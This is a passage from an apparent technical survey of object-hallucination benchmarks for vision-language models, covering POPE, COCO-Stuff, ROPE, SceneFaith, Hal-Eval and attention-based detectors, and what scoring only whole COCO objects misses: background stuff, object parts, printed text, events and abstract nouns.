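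Under this rule, the setting probably tests only a few categories. If categories appeared independently at the rates in the first table, 94% of the absent-object questions would be about person, chair, car or dining table, and adding cup would raise the share to 99%. POPE uses images with more than three labelled objects, so frequent categories are probably present more often than the table indicates, which would shift some questions to less frequent categories. Even if people were in three-quarters of the images and the other rates were doubled, the same four categories would account for about 83% of the questions, and all five for about 95%. In the random setting, those five would account for only about 5%.

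The adversarial setting depends more on the image, but it also favours person, chair and dining table because Li and colleagues rank the absent categories by co-occurrence without correcting for overall frequency. In the photograph with the backpack and the book, such a ranking would put "person" first.

Accuracy fell from the random to the popular to the adversarial setting, which Li and colleagues took as consistent with their earlier findings. This result adds to the caption counts because each POPE question names the object to look for. In a caption, the model chooses which objects to mention, so a category can have many errors just because the model mentions it often. InstructBLIP's accuracy and recall imply that it wrongly answered "yes" for 16% of the absent objects in the random setting, 31% in the popular setting and 45% in the adversarial setting.

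But the popular setting can only show that about five categories are harder than the rest of the list. Those categories may be harder because they were frequent in training, because they are plausible in almost any scene, or because annotators missed some instances of them. A mitigation method could also improve its score in this setting considerably by making a model answer "yes" less often for chairs, cars and dining tables, whatever its effect on the other categories.

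### Newer models and a wider vocabulary

If the effect of co-occurrence came only from the way COCO groups and counts its eighty names, and not from the model's expectations, it should disappear in a test that uses other names. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *When Prompts Override Vision*, with a benchmark called HalluScope. It has one set of 3,000 COCO images with questions about COCO's own categories, and another 3,000 with questions about objects that the vision model Florence-2 detects and names in the images. Each image has a question about one object that is present, one random absent object, and one absent object that fits the scene.

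To find the last of these, Khayatan and colleagues add up an object's PMI with everything in the image. This removes much of the advantage that frequent categories have under POPE's rules. In a baseball scene, the ten highest-ranked candidates included a baseball cap, a pitcher's mound, knee pads and a wristlet, none of which is on COCO's list. The table gives the percentage of absent objects for which each model correctly answered that the object was absent:

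| Model | COCO list, random | COCO list, fits the scene | Wider vocabulary, random | Wider vocabulary, fits the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91.1 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 62.4 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 85.6 | 61.2 | 76.5 | 59.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 94.1 | 64.9 | 91.7 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 97.9 | 86.8 | 95.2 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.2 | 81.5 | 94.0 | 79.5 |

All five models do worse on objects that fit the scene, with both vocabularies. For the two Qwen models, the drop is about the same size with each vocabulary (11 to 16 points). For the other three, it is 24 to 37 points with COCO's list and 17 to 25 points with the wider vocabulary. The effect therefore extends beyond COCO's eighty names, but for some models COCO's list makes it look larger than the wider vocabulary does. The newer models show the effect too, although the drop is much larger for InternVL3.5-8B than for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

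Some of the drop may come from mistakes about what is in the image. In the baseball scene, HalluScope uses a baseball cap as the absent object. Florence-2 had reported a cap in that image, but two other models removed it during verification. A VLM that answers "yes" may have made the same visual error as Florence-2, or there may really be a cap. Automated labels are most likely to be wrong about objects that would look natural in the scene, and this part of the benchmark uses those objects.

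Khayatan and colleagues also found that a question's wording can matter more than co-occurrence. When a question assumed an absent object was present (for example, by asking what colour the chair is), Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected the assumption in 65% of cases on COCO's list, while LLaVA-1.5-7B did so in only 6%.

HalluScope gives some reason to think that co-occurrence matters for less common objects, since PMI is often higher for them. But Khayatan and colleagues don't break down their results by how rare the object is. *CONCOR* doesn't settle the question either, because it compared random and co-occurring options only on COCO, though it repeated its tests on Open Images and Objects365.

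### Removing the object and keeping the scene

Altering one object in a familiar photograph gives more direct evidence of a model's learned associations. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes 500 images from COCO's training set, which VLM developers often use, and covers one object in each with a black patch. In the resulting benchmark, POPEv2, a model must say whether the object is present in the original image and in the covered version.

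LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly output "no" for only 49% of the covered objects, although it output "yes" for 95% of the visible ones. The correct "no" rate was 66% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 64% for InternVL2-8B and 78% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Larger models weren't reliably better. The rate was 94% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL and only 64% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

These errors can't come from a synonym list, because the models answer questions about a named object. They also don't depend on POPE's rule for choosing frequent categories, because the researchers chose which object to cover. But a black patch hides an object without showing that it is absent, so a model might reasonably infer that a person at a desk has a keyboard under the patch and answer "yes".

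Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that the bias comes mainly from the last step, in which the unembedding matrix turns hidden states into words. They trained linear probes on ordinary images to detect whether an object was present, then tested them on the covered images. At the last layer, probes on the language model's image tokens were still about 95% accurate, while the model's own answers were 81% accurate. In one caption of a scene with a remote control, a bed and a person, the absent "TV" and "laptop" received higher scores than absent objects that appear less often with a remote, which fits a learned association. However, the model may not use the information that a probe finds, so the accuracy gap doesn't prove that the bias comes mainly from the last step.

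The researchers also report that models hallucinate more on images from their training data than on other images. This suggests that training plays a part, but the finding concerns familiarity with particular images, while the 2023 claim was about how often categories appear. To test that claim, researchers could train the same model twice on data that differ only in the frequency of a few categories, for example by removing most of the chairs from one version. If the model trained with fewer chairs then invented fewer chairs in the same test images, scored with the same list, frequency in training would be the likely cause.

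## Background regions, object parts and materials

All eighty of COCO's categories are whole objects. CHAIR and POPE therefore do not test for hallucinated background regions, such as sand, snow, walls and sky, which fill most of an average photograph. They also do not test for hallucinated object parts, such as wheels, handles and legs.

### Where a thing ends

In *COCO-Stuff*, Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari (2016) collect five criteria from earlier work for distinguishing things from stuff. Things have a characteristic shape and size, have identifiable parts, and can be counted. Stuff has no fixed shape or size, usually has a strong texture, and doesn't divide into individual instances. The criterion about parts is the easiest to apply, because a piece of grass is still grass, but a wheel is not a car. A part is a separately named component of a thing.

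These criteria conflict in many ordinary cases:

- **A forest.** *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) gives forest as an example of stuff, while the review *Panoptic Segmentation* (2021) lists trees among the countable things. Caesar and colleagues file trees under vegetation, so even a lone tree on a lawn is stuff in their labels.
- **A crowd.** Each person is a thing, but Caesar and colleagues note that a large number of people can also pass for a single region.
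- **A puddle.** People count puddles, but a puddle can have any shape, and half of one is still a puddle.
- **A table leg.** It has a shape and people can count it, but it normally appears as part of a table. CHAIR has no entry for legs and would probably read the phrase as a dining table, because its synonym file contains "table".

*Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) says that a dataset's creators usually decide which classes are stuff, and that many never specify which ones are. COCO has classified some objects both ways. Mirrors and doors were on its original list of 91 things. COCO's later panoptic labels assign every pixel to a thing or to stuff, and the class list in *CoLLaVO* (2024) shows mirrors and doors as stuff, along with pillows, curtains and blankets. A pillow meets most of the criteria for a thing, so "stuff" in these labels partly means anything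 outside the eighty object categories.

### What thing-only scoring misses

The five human captions for one COCO photograph of a train at a station also mention the track, the station, a bridge and some towers. Caesar and colleagues point out that the train is the only "thing" the captions mention, as opposed to background "stuff". If a VLM described a similar photograph and added a bridge that wasn't there, CHAIR would check only the train and miss the error.

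To see how common such words are, Caesar and colleagues manually sorted the 600 most frequent nouns in COCO's human captions, ignoring nouns like "day" and "view" that don't name anything physical. Stuff nouns accounted for 38.2% of the remaining mentions. The share could be different in a VLM's longer descriptions.

Background words can also affect which objects a model mentions next. Suppose a photograph shows a dog in a gravel car park, and a model writes, "A dog runs along a sandy beach past a surfboard." CHAIR counts the dog as correct and the surfboard as hallucinated, but does not check the beach. The word "beach" may have made "surfboard" more likely. If so, a researcher who examines only the word "surfboard" would miss the cause. An invented "snow on the roof" could similarly make a model more likely to mention skis.

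There is good evidence that image context has this kind of effect. *SpurLens* (2025) searches for visual cues that lead a model to report an absent object, and found, for example, that a feeder makes LLaVA report a bird. On COCO images without the target object, models hallucinated it at least five times as often when strong cues were present. But a feeder is an object rather than a background region, and these cues are in the image rather than the caption. A direct test would give a model the same photograph with two caption openings, only one of which mentions a beach, and compare how often it then hallucinates a surfboard.

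### Labels for stuff and parts

COCO-Stuff adds labels for 91 classes of stuff to all 164,000 images in COCO's 2017 release and keeps the eighty object categories. Software divided each image into about 1,000 small regions, and annotators used a digital brush to assign classes to them. The existing object outlines stayed fixed. In these annotations, stuff covers 69.1% of the pixels. About 6% of pixels have no label, because none of the classes fitted or the annotator couldn't tell what they showed.

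When three annotators each labelled the stuff in the same 30 images, pairs of them agreed on 73.6% of the labels on average. In a separate check, one annotator labelled ten images twice by the same method and matched their own first attempt 98.7% of the time. The disagreement between people therefore seems to be mostly about what to call a region, not where it ends.

COCO's panoptic labels merge the 91 kinds of stuff into 53. Caesar and colleagues estimate that ADE20K, another dataset that labels whole scenes, has 1,242 stuff classes and 1,451 thing classes in about 25,000 images. Most of these classes are rare, and only 20 of the stuff classes appear in at least 1,000 images, compared with 84 in COCO-Stuff. ADE20K's annotators also typed in their own class names, which can leave two names for the same region.

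Researchers can study object parts with PartImageNet, which outlines the parts of objects in ImageNet photographs, and PACO, which covers everyday objects and also records colours and materials. *PARTONOMY* (2025) combines existing part datasets with new images, and has 862 part labels for 534 kinds of object. Models must outline the parts they name. LISA-13B, a VLM built to produce outlines, scored only 5.9% on a measure of overlap with the true regions. This result is weak evidence about hallucination, because a model can correctly detect a part and still outline it badly.

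### Why counts and boxes don't fit

Object datasets usually record each instance and draw a box around it. Neither works well for "stuff" such as grass or paths. *Fluid Annotation* (2018) explains that it doesn't matter whether an annotator marks the grass in an image as one region or several. A box around a path that runs from one corner of a photograph to the opposite corner would cover the whole image. *Panoptic Segmentation* (2018), which introduced the task of labelling objects and stuff together, therefore defines labelling stuff as giving each pixel a class.

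A question such as "Is there snow in the image?" avoids both problems, but it needs a minimum area, since a few white pixels on a distant mountain shouldn't be enough for a "yes". It also needs a rule for overlapping names. Caesar and colleagues describe an older dataset in which some annotators wrote "grass" and others "field" for the same kind of region. They prevented this in COCO-Stuff by making the classes mutually exclusive, but the everyday meanings of such words still overlap. If a football pitch is labelled "playingfield", a model that answers "yes" to a question about grass could be right and still be marked wrong.

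Asking about an absent class also requires reliable evidence that it is absent, and unlabelled pixels weaken that evidence. If 6% of a 640 × 480 image in COCO-Stuff is unlabelled, that is over 18,000 pixels, enough to contain a puddle. A careful test would skip images with large unlabelled areas and ask about an absent class only when no similar class is present.

The data for such a test already exist. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (2021) turned COCO-Stuff into 171 yes-or-no tasks, one for each class of thing or stuff, to study how image classifiers depend on context. POPE's questions have almost the same form. Researchers could also label images automatically, as some versions of POPE do with the segmentation model SEEM, but stuff may be harder to label this way. Caesar and colleagues trained a segmentation system, now very old, that averaged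 58.3% accuracy per class on things and 33.5% on stuff.

### ROPE and the objects it keeps

*Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced ROPE (Recognition-based Object Probing Evaluation), which draws red boxes around five objects in a photograph and asks the model to name each one from a list of fifty classes. The images come from COCO's panoptic dataset and ADE20K, which both label stuff such as sky and grass. ROPE doesn't test stuff, though, because it keeps only the fifty most frequent thing classes. It also leaves out small objects, dropping any whose box covers less than 1% of the image.

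The table gives the percentage of correct names for images outside the datasets' training sets. "Together" means the model names all five objects in one answer.

| Model | Same class, together | Same class, one at a time | Five classes, together | Five classes, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 63.1 | 71.9 | 8.4 | 23.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 79.4 | 77.9 | 17.7 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 79.8 | 54.5 | 53.7 |

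In ROPE, all three models did much worse when the objects belonged to five different classes. Naming the objects together made this worse for the LLaVA models, but not for GPT-4o. These models are now old. Every box in ROPE contains a real object, so an error is a wrong name for something visible. CHAIR would often count the same error as a hallucination, although it differs from reporting a bench on an empty pavement.

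One of ROPE's experiments bears on how earlier words affect later ones. The first four boxes contained objects of one class and the fifth contained something else, and the researchers inserted the correct names for the first four into the answer. LLaVA's accuracy on the fifth object fell almost to zero because it nearly always repeated the earlier name. When asked about that object alone, it was right 23% of the time. Text already in the answer can evidently outweigh the image, although repeating a name in a list is a much cruder effect than "beach" leading to "surfboard".

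### Removing a part

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, test object parts directly. They removed an expected part of an object, such as the engines of an aeroplane, from each of 118 photographs, mostly with an AI image editor. People then checked the edits and discarded any that had failed or looked unnatural. Unlike the black patches in POPEv2, these edits fill in the gap, so the picture shows the object without the part.

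Ten models had to say whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the original photographs, they correctly reported the part as present in 93% to 98% of cases. On the edited ones, they correctly chose "not visible" in only 44% to 75%. These are the results for four of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Original: part reported | Edited: "clearly visible" | Edited: "hard to see" | Edited: "not visible" (correct) |
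|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3 | 16.1 | 39.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8 | 51.7 | 0.8 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.9 | 22.9 | 1.7 | 75.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest accuracy of the ten, but it chose "clearly visible" least often. Most of its errors were "hard to see" answers, a weaker claim than "clearly visible". Two of the three options mean that the part is present, so random guessing would score 33% on the edited images and 67% on the originals.

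Guo and colleagues also told the models that an object detector had failed to find the part. The ten models scored between 58% and 73% when they were told this before their first answer. When they were told afterwards and asked again, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 82%, but most of the others stayed below 70%. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2. Guo and colleagues suggest that models expect complete objects especially strongly because photographs of aeroplanes without engines are rare, unlike photographs of bathrooms without toothbrushes.

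The images were picked by hand to show that the problem exists, and each one counts for almost a percentage point, so the differences between models are approximate. The test also names the part, whereas a model describing the same aeroplane unprompted might never mention its engines. Still, even recent models made this error often, and CHAIR would score "an aeroplane with two engines" as correct because it checks only the aeroplane.

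### Materials

A material can be a region of its own, such as gravel, or a property of an object, as in "a wooden bench". COCO-Stuff labels some material regions and has separate classes for brick, concrete and wooden walls. It can't be used to check what an object like the bench is made of, because each pixel has only one label and the bench's pixels are labeled "bench".

Studies of materials mostly test recognition. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the best model came close to human accuracy at matching materials in 3D scenes, even when both the object and its surroundings changed. But the models did far worse than people at matching flat textures, which people find easier. In *AppCon-Bench*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) found systematic differences between people and VLMs on five tasks that vary an object's shape and lighting.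 Neither benchmark measures how often models name the wrong material in captions, such as calling a plastic bench wooden.

Some test designers exclude background on purpose, even when they have no fixed list of objects. AutoHallusion, which generates hallucination tests, asks a language model to suggest objects. Its prompt, reprinted in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), rules out "Ocean" as too abstract and recommends "fish" instead.

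### Internal signals that expect a compact object

Several methods for detecting hallucination look at where in the image a word's attention goes. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, state the underlying assumption most clearly: if an object is really there, its word should align strongly with a specific region. They turn this into an attention dispersion score. For LLaVA-1.5, the image is a grid of 24 × 24 patches. In each layer, the method keeps the 10% of patches that receive the most attention, groups neighbouring ones and discards very small groups. The score is then:

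$$\text{ADS} = (1 - m)\,\hat{H}$$

Here *m* is the attention that falls on the remaining groups, and *Ĥ* is the entropy of the attention outside the top 10%, scaled from 0 (all of it on one patch) to 1 (spread evenly). A low score indicates compact attention, and Nguyen and colleagues found lower scores for real objects than for hallucinated ones.

As a hypothetical example involving stuff, suppose a word's attention to the image adds up to 1 and the top patches form one group.

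| Word | Where the attention goes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "cup", correct | 80% on 40 patches, the rest spread evenly | about 0.2 |
| "beach", correct | 80% on 346 patches (60% of the image), the rest spread evenly | about 0.84 |
| any word, hallucinated | spread evenly over the whole image | about 0.88 |

The score barely separates a correct "beach" from a hallucination, because attention for the correct word covers the whole beach. Real attention might instead focus on a small patch of sand when the model writes "beach", and then the score would work.

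Nguyen and colleagues don't report results for stuff separately. Their full detector, which adds a measure of similarity between the word and the image patches, reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94 on captions of COCO images. GPT-4o labeled the words, so they may include some stuff, but its labels could inflate the result. The published prompt asks for objects that appear neither in the human captions nor in COCO's list for the image. If GPT-4o followed the prompt literally, it would label a real gravel path as a hallucination when no human caption mentioned it. The detector would also flag the path because attention to it is scattered, and this mistake would be scored as a correct detection.

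Other methods make similar assumptions. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) concentrates the model's attention, which could do harm if the model needs a wide view to identify snow correctly. Park and Li (2025), in *GLSim*, compare a word with the most relevant image patches and got their best results on LLaVA with 32 of 576 patches. That may be enough for stuff, since every patch of sand shows sand, but a small patch of snow can also look like a white wall. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) tests its detector on POPE and on the twenty PASCAL VOC categories, all of which are things. None of these results shows whether compactness separates real stuff from invented stuff.

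The assumption doesn't always hold for things either. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied LaViDa-LLaDA, a model that fills in its answer over many steps instead of writing from left to right. In the three layers it examined, neither the amount of attention on the image nor its spread differed meaningfully between correct and hallucinated words. When the model settled on a word was more informative. In one example, it settled on the correct "sofa" at step 19, but on the hallucinated "clock" and "vase" only at steps 127 and 126.

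Parts raise the opposite problem, because they can be smaller than a patch. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) tests whether a model's internal values at a patch identify the part shown there, using 2,840 part regions in 567 images. The paper notes that one patch can contain several parts, and that a part may be unrecognisable without the rest of the object. All of these parts are present in the images, so the test doesn't show whether the same values could be used to detect an invented part. The edited photographs in MissingBench-Verified would allow researchers to test this on any model whose internal values they can access.

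## Written text, events and abstract things

Suppose a VLM gives this caption for a street photograph: "Outside Rosie's Cafe, a woman celebrates her birthday in an atmosphere of calm." CHAIR checks only the woman. The score would be the same if the cafe's sign showed a different name, the woman were waiting for a bus, and a fight were going on behind her. COCO's annotators recorded which kinds of object each image contains, and a sign's wording, an event and a mood are not kinds of object. The category "stop sign" covers only the sign, so a caption that misquotes the word on it still receives full credit.

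### Reading the expected word

A transcription of a sign can be checked letter by letter, so false reports of text are easier to identify than most other hallucinations. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, edited a photograph of a motel sign to read "MMOTEL". VLMs still transcribed it as "MOTEL", and they transcribed "PULLa" on another edited sign as "PULL". Both transcriptions are false, although a caption that called the building a motel may well be correct. The researchers suggest that models tend to produce meaningful words because they were trained mostly on text that makes sense.

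TextHalu-Bench has 1,730 samples from existing collections of photographed text, chosen to include isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare words. In one task, a model lists the words it can see, which must match the real ones exactly except for capitalization. In the other, it picks the right text from a few options. The average F1 was 96.8 for people, 45.3 for GPT-4o and 21.4 for LLaVA-1.5. Both models are now old, and the score doesn't distinguish misreading a letter, such as reading "MMOTEL" as "MNOTEL", from producing the word the model would expect there, "MOTEL".

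Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, count these errors separately with a benchmark called SceneFaith. They misspelled ordinary words and had an image generator put each misspelling into a scene that fits the correct word, such as "dolphiin" on a sign beside a dolphin. They kept an image only if the misspelling was legible without the scene and the correct spelling did not appear elsewhere in the image. Each of the 781 images has a red box around the text, and they prompted the model to return only the text inside it.

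All 15 models sometimes gave the expected word instead of the printed one, at rates from 8% to 59%, with an average of 26%. The table shows six of them, in per cent:

| Model | Exact copy | Expected word | Other error | Expected word, text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.8 | 9.0 | 1.3 | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0 | 12.2 | 2.8 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.1 | 19.5 | 2.4 | 40.2 |
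| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 62.2 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 48.5 | 37.9 | 13.6 | 47.4 |
| InternVL3-38B | 32.3 | 58.5 | 9.2 | 60.5 |

GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct gave the expected word equally often, but the Qwen model made far more errors of other kinds. Blurring the text made every model give the expected word more often. Guessing from context is reasonable when letters are hard to read, and the prompt gave the models no way to express doubt. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before answering gave the expected word almost twice as often as the version that doesn't. There was a similar gap at 32 billion parameters but none at 235 billion. In one case, the model included the correct reading, "uher", in its reasoning but then settled on "usher".

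A model could correct "dolphiin" from its knowledge of spelling alone, without using the dolphin. To test the effect of the scene, Cheng and colleagues gave four models the same images with everything outside the red box painted grey, and then only a crop of the text. The table gives the percentage of answers with the expected word:

| Model | Full image | Grey surroundings | Crop |
|---|---|---|---|
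| GPT-5.2 | 29.6 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44.4 | 24.3 | 7.6 |

The grey version keeps the text's pixels, size and position, so the drop in substitutions must come from removing the surroundings, including any clutter or other text. About four-fifths of the substitutions disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a little under half for Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking. Expectations about spelling probably explain much of the remainder. The crop results are harder to interpret because the researchers enlarged some crops and had selected images whose text was legible in a crop.

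The errors in SceneFaith look like the co-occurrence effect in POPE, where models do worse on absent objects that fit the scene. But a missing label can't explain them, because the researchers specified the exact letters and checked that they were legible. The error rates are for images designed to mislead, so they don't show how often models misread ordinary signs.

VLMs make similar errors with documents. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found that VLMs reading historical Uruguayan documents silently corrected some spelling mistakes and left others. DocTR, a conventional text-recognition program, appeared to copy the spelling as written, although it misread some letters. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) tests models on ancient Greek editions with the letters scrambled in some versions and the word order in others, to separate expectations about spelling from those about word order. *Seeing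 is Believing?* (2025) uses partly illegible documents, such as a prescription with a clear dosage unit but an unreadable frequency. The model should not fill in the missing part from general knowledge.

VLMs can silently correct misspellings as they read, but they are poor proofreaders. In *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, Liang and Zhang (2025) asked models to correct real misspellings in images, and the models did much worse than people, possibly because a model that reads "dolphiin" as "dolphin" doesn't detect the error.

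### Reporting text that isn't there

Models report text in logos that contain no words. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, tested four models on wordless logos such as the McDonald's arches. The models avoided inventing text in only 34% (LLaVA-1.6) to 47% (OpenAI's o3) of cases, although all four read at least 99.5% of text-only logos correctly. Telling them to extract only visible text didn't solve the problem. A scorer needs to know whether the output "McDonald's" is meant to name the company, which is correct, or to report text in the image, which is false.

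The researchers traced part of this error to LLaVA-1.6's projector, the network that connects its vision encoder to its language model. They trained a classifier to predict from the projector's output whether the model would invent text, then set the most predictive dimensions to zero. The model then invented substantially less text and could still read real text. Changing the model's internal values gives better evidence about the cause than a correlation would.

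### Layers and heads involved in reading

Liu and colleagues looked for the layers in which the expected word wins. They took the first token where a model's answer departs from the real text and computed how strongly each layer *l* favours the wrong token:

$$S_l = \frac{P_l(\text{wrong})}{P_l(\text{wrong}) + P_l(\text{right})}$$

The probabilities come from applying the model's output layer to the hidden states, as in the logit lens. In two models, layers whose attention focused more on the text region favoured the wrong token less, with rank correlations between −0.68 and −0.80. The researchers suggest the attention causes the difference, but both quantities could change with depth for unrelated reasons.

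They then took the hidden state from the layer most focused on the text and mixed a little of it into the last layer. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's TextHalu-Bench score from 48.3 to 53.8, but LLaVA-NeXT gained only 0.6 points. Qwen2.5-VL's POPE score rose from 85.9 to 86.7, so POPE would have given little indication of how much the change helped with reading.

Other studies examine attention heads, the units within each layer that compute attention in parallel. In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) searched for heads that attend to the right part of an image when a model copies text from it. Disabling the top twenty of these heads in Qwen2-VL-7B lowered its score on questions about scanned documents from 76.3 to 59.7, while disabling twenty random heads lowered it only to 75.1. Its score on a text-only task hardly changed.

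These heads may not be specific to reading. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of the top 10% of reading heads with averages, and all four models they tested lost the ability to transcribe words. But when they redirected the same heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to a bird's wing, the model produced "feathers".

Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether reading heads are separate from the heads that copy words from a text prompt. Baek and colleagues call the two groups distinct, whereas *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) reports that they overlap. The disagreement is partly about how much the groups can overlap and still be called distinct, since in Baek and colleagues' own figures for Qwen2-VL-7B, about a third of the heads in either group belong to both. All three studies of heads examine correct reading, so they don't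 show whether the heads miss the extra M in "MMOTEL" or detect it before later processing removes it.

### Events and the objects they bring with them

A model can also misreport what is happening in a picture. *Hal-Eval* (Jiang, Ye et al., 2024) treats event hallucination as a separate category, defined as an invented object with a whole event built around it. In one example, a model describes zebras and adds that a kangaroo is hopping near them, seemingly looking for food. The sentence makes claims about an object, its position, an action and a purpose. COCO has a category for zebras but not for kangaroos, so CHAIR would not detect the error.

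This definition excludes false events that involve only real objects. If a model describes two dancers as fighting, the fight is false but both people are present. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) covers this case for video by counting any verb for an action that doesn't occur. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) also counts errors in an action's target or manner, as well as errors such as "catching" for "throwing". A still photograph often can't show whether someone is catching or throwing a ball, since a ball in the air near their hands can look the same either way.

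Some later work has no separate category for events. For R²-HalBench, a benchmark in *Seeing is Believing* (2025), three people checked each of 3,000 descriptions and sorted errors into objects, attributes and relations. They would have to classify the kangaroo under objects or relations, which would hide that its errors belong together.

*Hal-Eval* tests for event hallucination in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 adds a false event to a correct caption, and the model must decide whether the caption matches the image. In the second, the model writes its own description, and a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained to detect hallucinations compares it with the image and classifies any errors. The table shows results from the second test on COCO images. The last column multiplies the share of descriptions with any hallucination by the share of those descriptions that contained a false event.

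| Model | Average length in tokens | Any hallucination | False event |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 10 | 10.9% | 0.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 81 | 64.5% | 33.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10 | 44.3% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85 | 55.4% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4V | 22 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4V | 80 | 22.4% | 6.8% |

A ten-token caption has little room for an event, so some increase in false events is expected as captions get longer. But InstructBLIP's captions became eight times as long, and its false events increased by a much larger factor. The detector was trained on captions that language models had deliberately made false, including some with invented events, and it may label errors as events more readily than a person would. Its overall scores agreed better with people's judgments than CHAIR's did (a correlation of 0.47 against 0.18), though on only 50 images. All these models are old, so the rates may not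 apply to current ones.

A model that invents an event can also invent objects to go with it, much as inventing a beach might lead it to add a surfboard. Suppose a photograph shows four people eating at a restaurant, and a model writes, "They are celebrating a birthday, with a cake and candles on the table and balloons behind them." Once the model has written "birthday", it is more likely to mention cake, candles and balloons. CHAIR would count the cake as hallucinated but not the birthday, candles or balloons. A mitigation method that removed only the cake would improve the score, even though the caption would still describe a false birthday.

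A model can also invent the object first and then give it actions, as with the kangaroo. *Hal-Eval* can't show how often each order occurs, because its definition of event hallucination requires an invented object. Comparing two caption openings for the same photograph, such as "They are celebrating" and "They are eating", would help here too.

### Which abstract nouns can be false

Abstract nouns differ in whether anything visible could make them false:

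| Claim | What would make it true | Can a photograph settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| "a shadow on the wall" | An object blocks light and leaves a darker area | Usually, though a stain can look similar |
| "a reflection in the window" | The glass shows an image of something | Usually |
| "a queue" | People or vehicles are waiting in line | Often, though the waiting is partly an inference |
| "a birthday celebration" | The people are marking someone's birthday | Sometimes |
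| "the woman feels nostalgic" | She has that feeling | Rarely |
| "an air of nostalgia", "a sense of peace" | No agreed condition | No |

"Hallucination" has a definite meaning for shadows, reflections and queues, despite borderline cases such as a queue of two. A POPE-style question would work for all three. "Is there nostalgia in the image?" has the same form but no right answer, because two people can see the same things in a picture and disagree about whether nostalgia is there.

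Claims about the birthday and the woman's feelings are different because they are true or false, but much of the evidence lies outside the picture. Whether such a claim is a hallucination depends on the definition. Ben-Kish and colleagues count details that cannot be inferred from the image, so an unsupported mention of a birthday would qualify even if it really was someone's birthday. If a hallucination has to be false, the photograph alone may not be enough to decide.

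An interpretation can fit a scene badly. Most people would reject "a sense of peace" as a description of a riot. Researchers could measure how many people reject it, but they would be measuring agreement rather than truth. The word "calm" can express an interpretation, as in "a calm mood", or a checkable claim, as in "calm water", which means water without large waves.

A logo can suggest a factual claim, such as that a bag is expensive, as well as an impression with no definite truth condition, such as "an air of sophistication". The picture may not be enough to check the factual claim. Li and colleagues report that models associate Louis Vuitton with luxury and Chanel with sophistication, and warn that an imitation emblem could make a description sound more "premium".

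A scorer without a fixed object list may still skip abstract nouns that can be false. Ben-Kish and colleagues' open-vocabulary benchmark, OpenCHAIR, keeps only nouns that people rate as highly concrete. Excluding "nostalgia" makes sense, but such a filter could also exclude "queue" or "reflection", depending on their ratings and the cut-off. A picture also can't confirm every concrete noun. OpenCHAIR's object types include "grandfather", but a photograph of an old man doesn't show whether he has grandchildren. They also include "text", so the benchmark can check whether an image contains writing, but not whether the model has read it correctly.

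## Species, brands, landmarks and named people

Suppose a photograph shows a house sparrow on a garden fence. If a VLM writes "a finch on the fence", the bird is there and only its name is wrong. If it also writes "a robin in the tree" and the tree is empty, it has described a bird that isn't there. CHAIR accepts both claims, because it replaces the names of bird species with "bird" and the photograph does contain a bird. It would flag the robin only in a picture with no birds. Even without that replacement, COCO's labels couldn't show that "finch" is wrong, because they use only everyday names such as "bird".

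### From category to individual

Names run from a broad category (bird, car, person) through a species, breed or car model (house sparrow, Volkswagen Golf) to an individual, such as Cologne Cathedral or Lionel Messi. When a model gets the category wrong, often nothing in the picture fits the word, but when it gets the species or individual wrong, it has usually misnamed a real object. Missing knowledge can cause such misnaming. A model that never learned to recognise house sparrows may answer "finch", use the broader word "bird" or reply that it can't identify the species.

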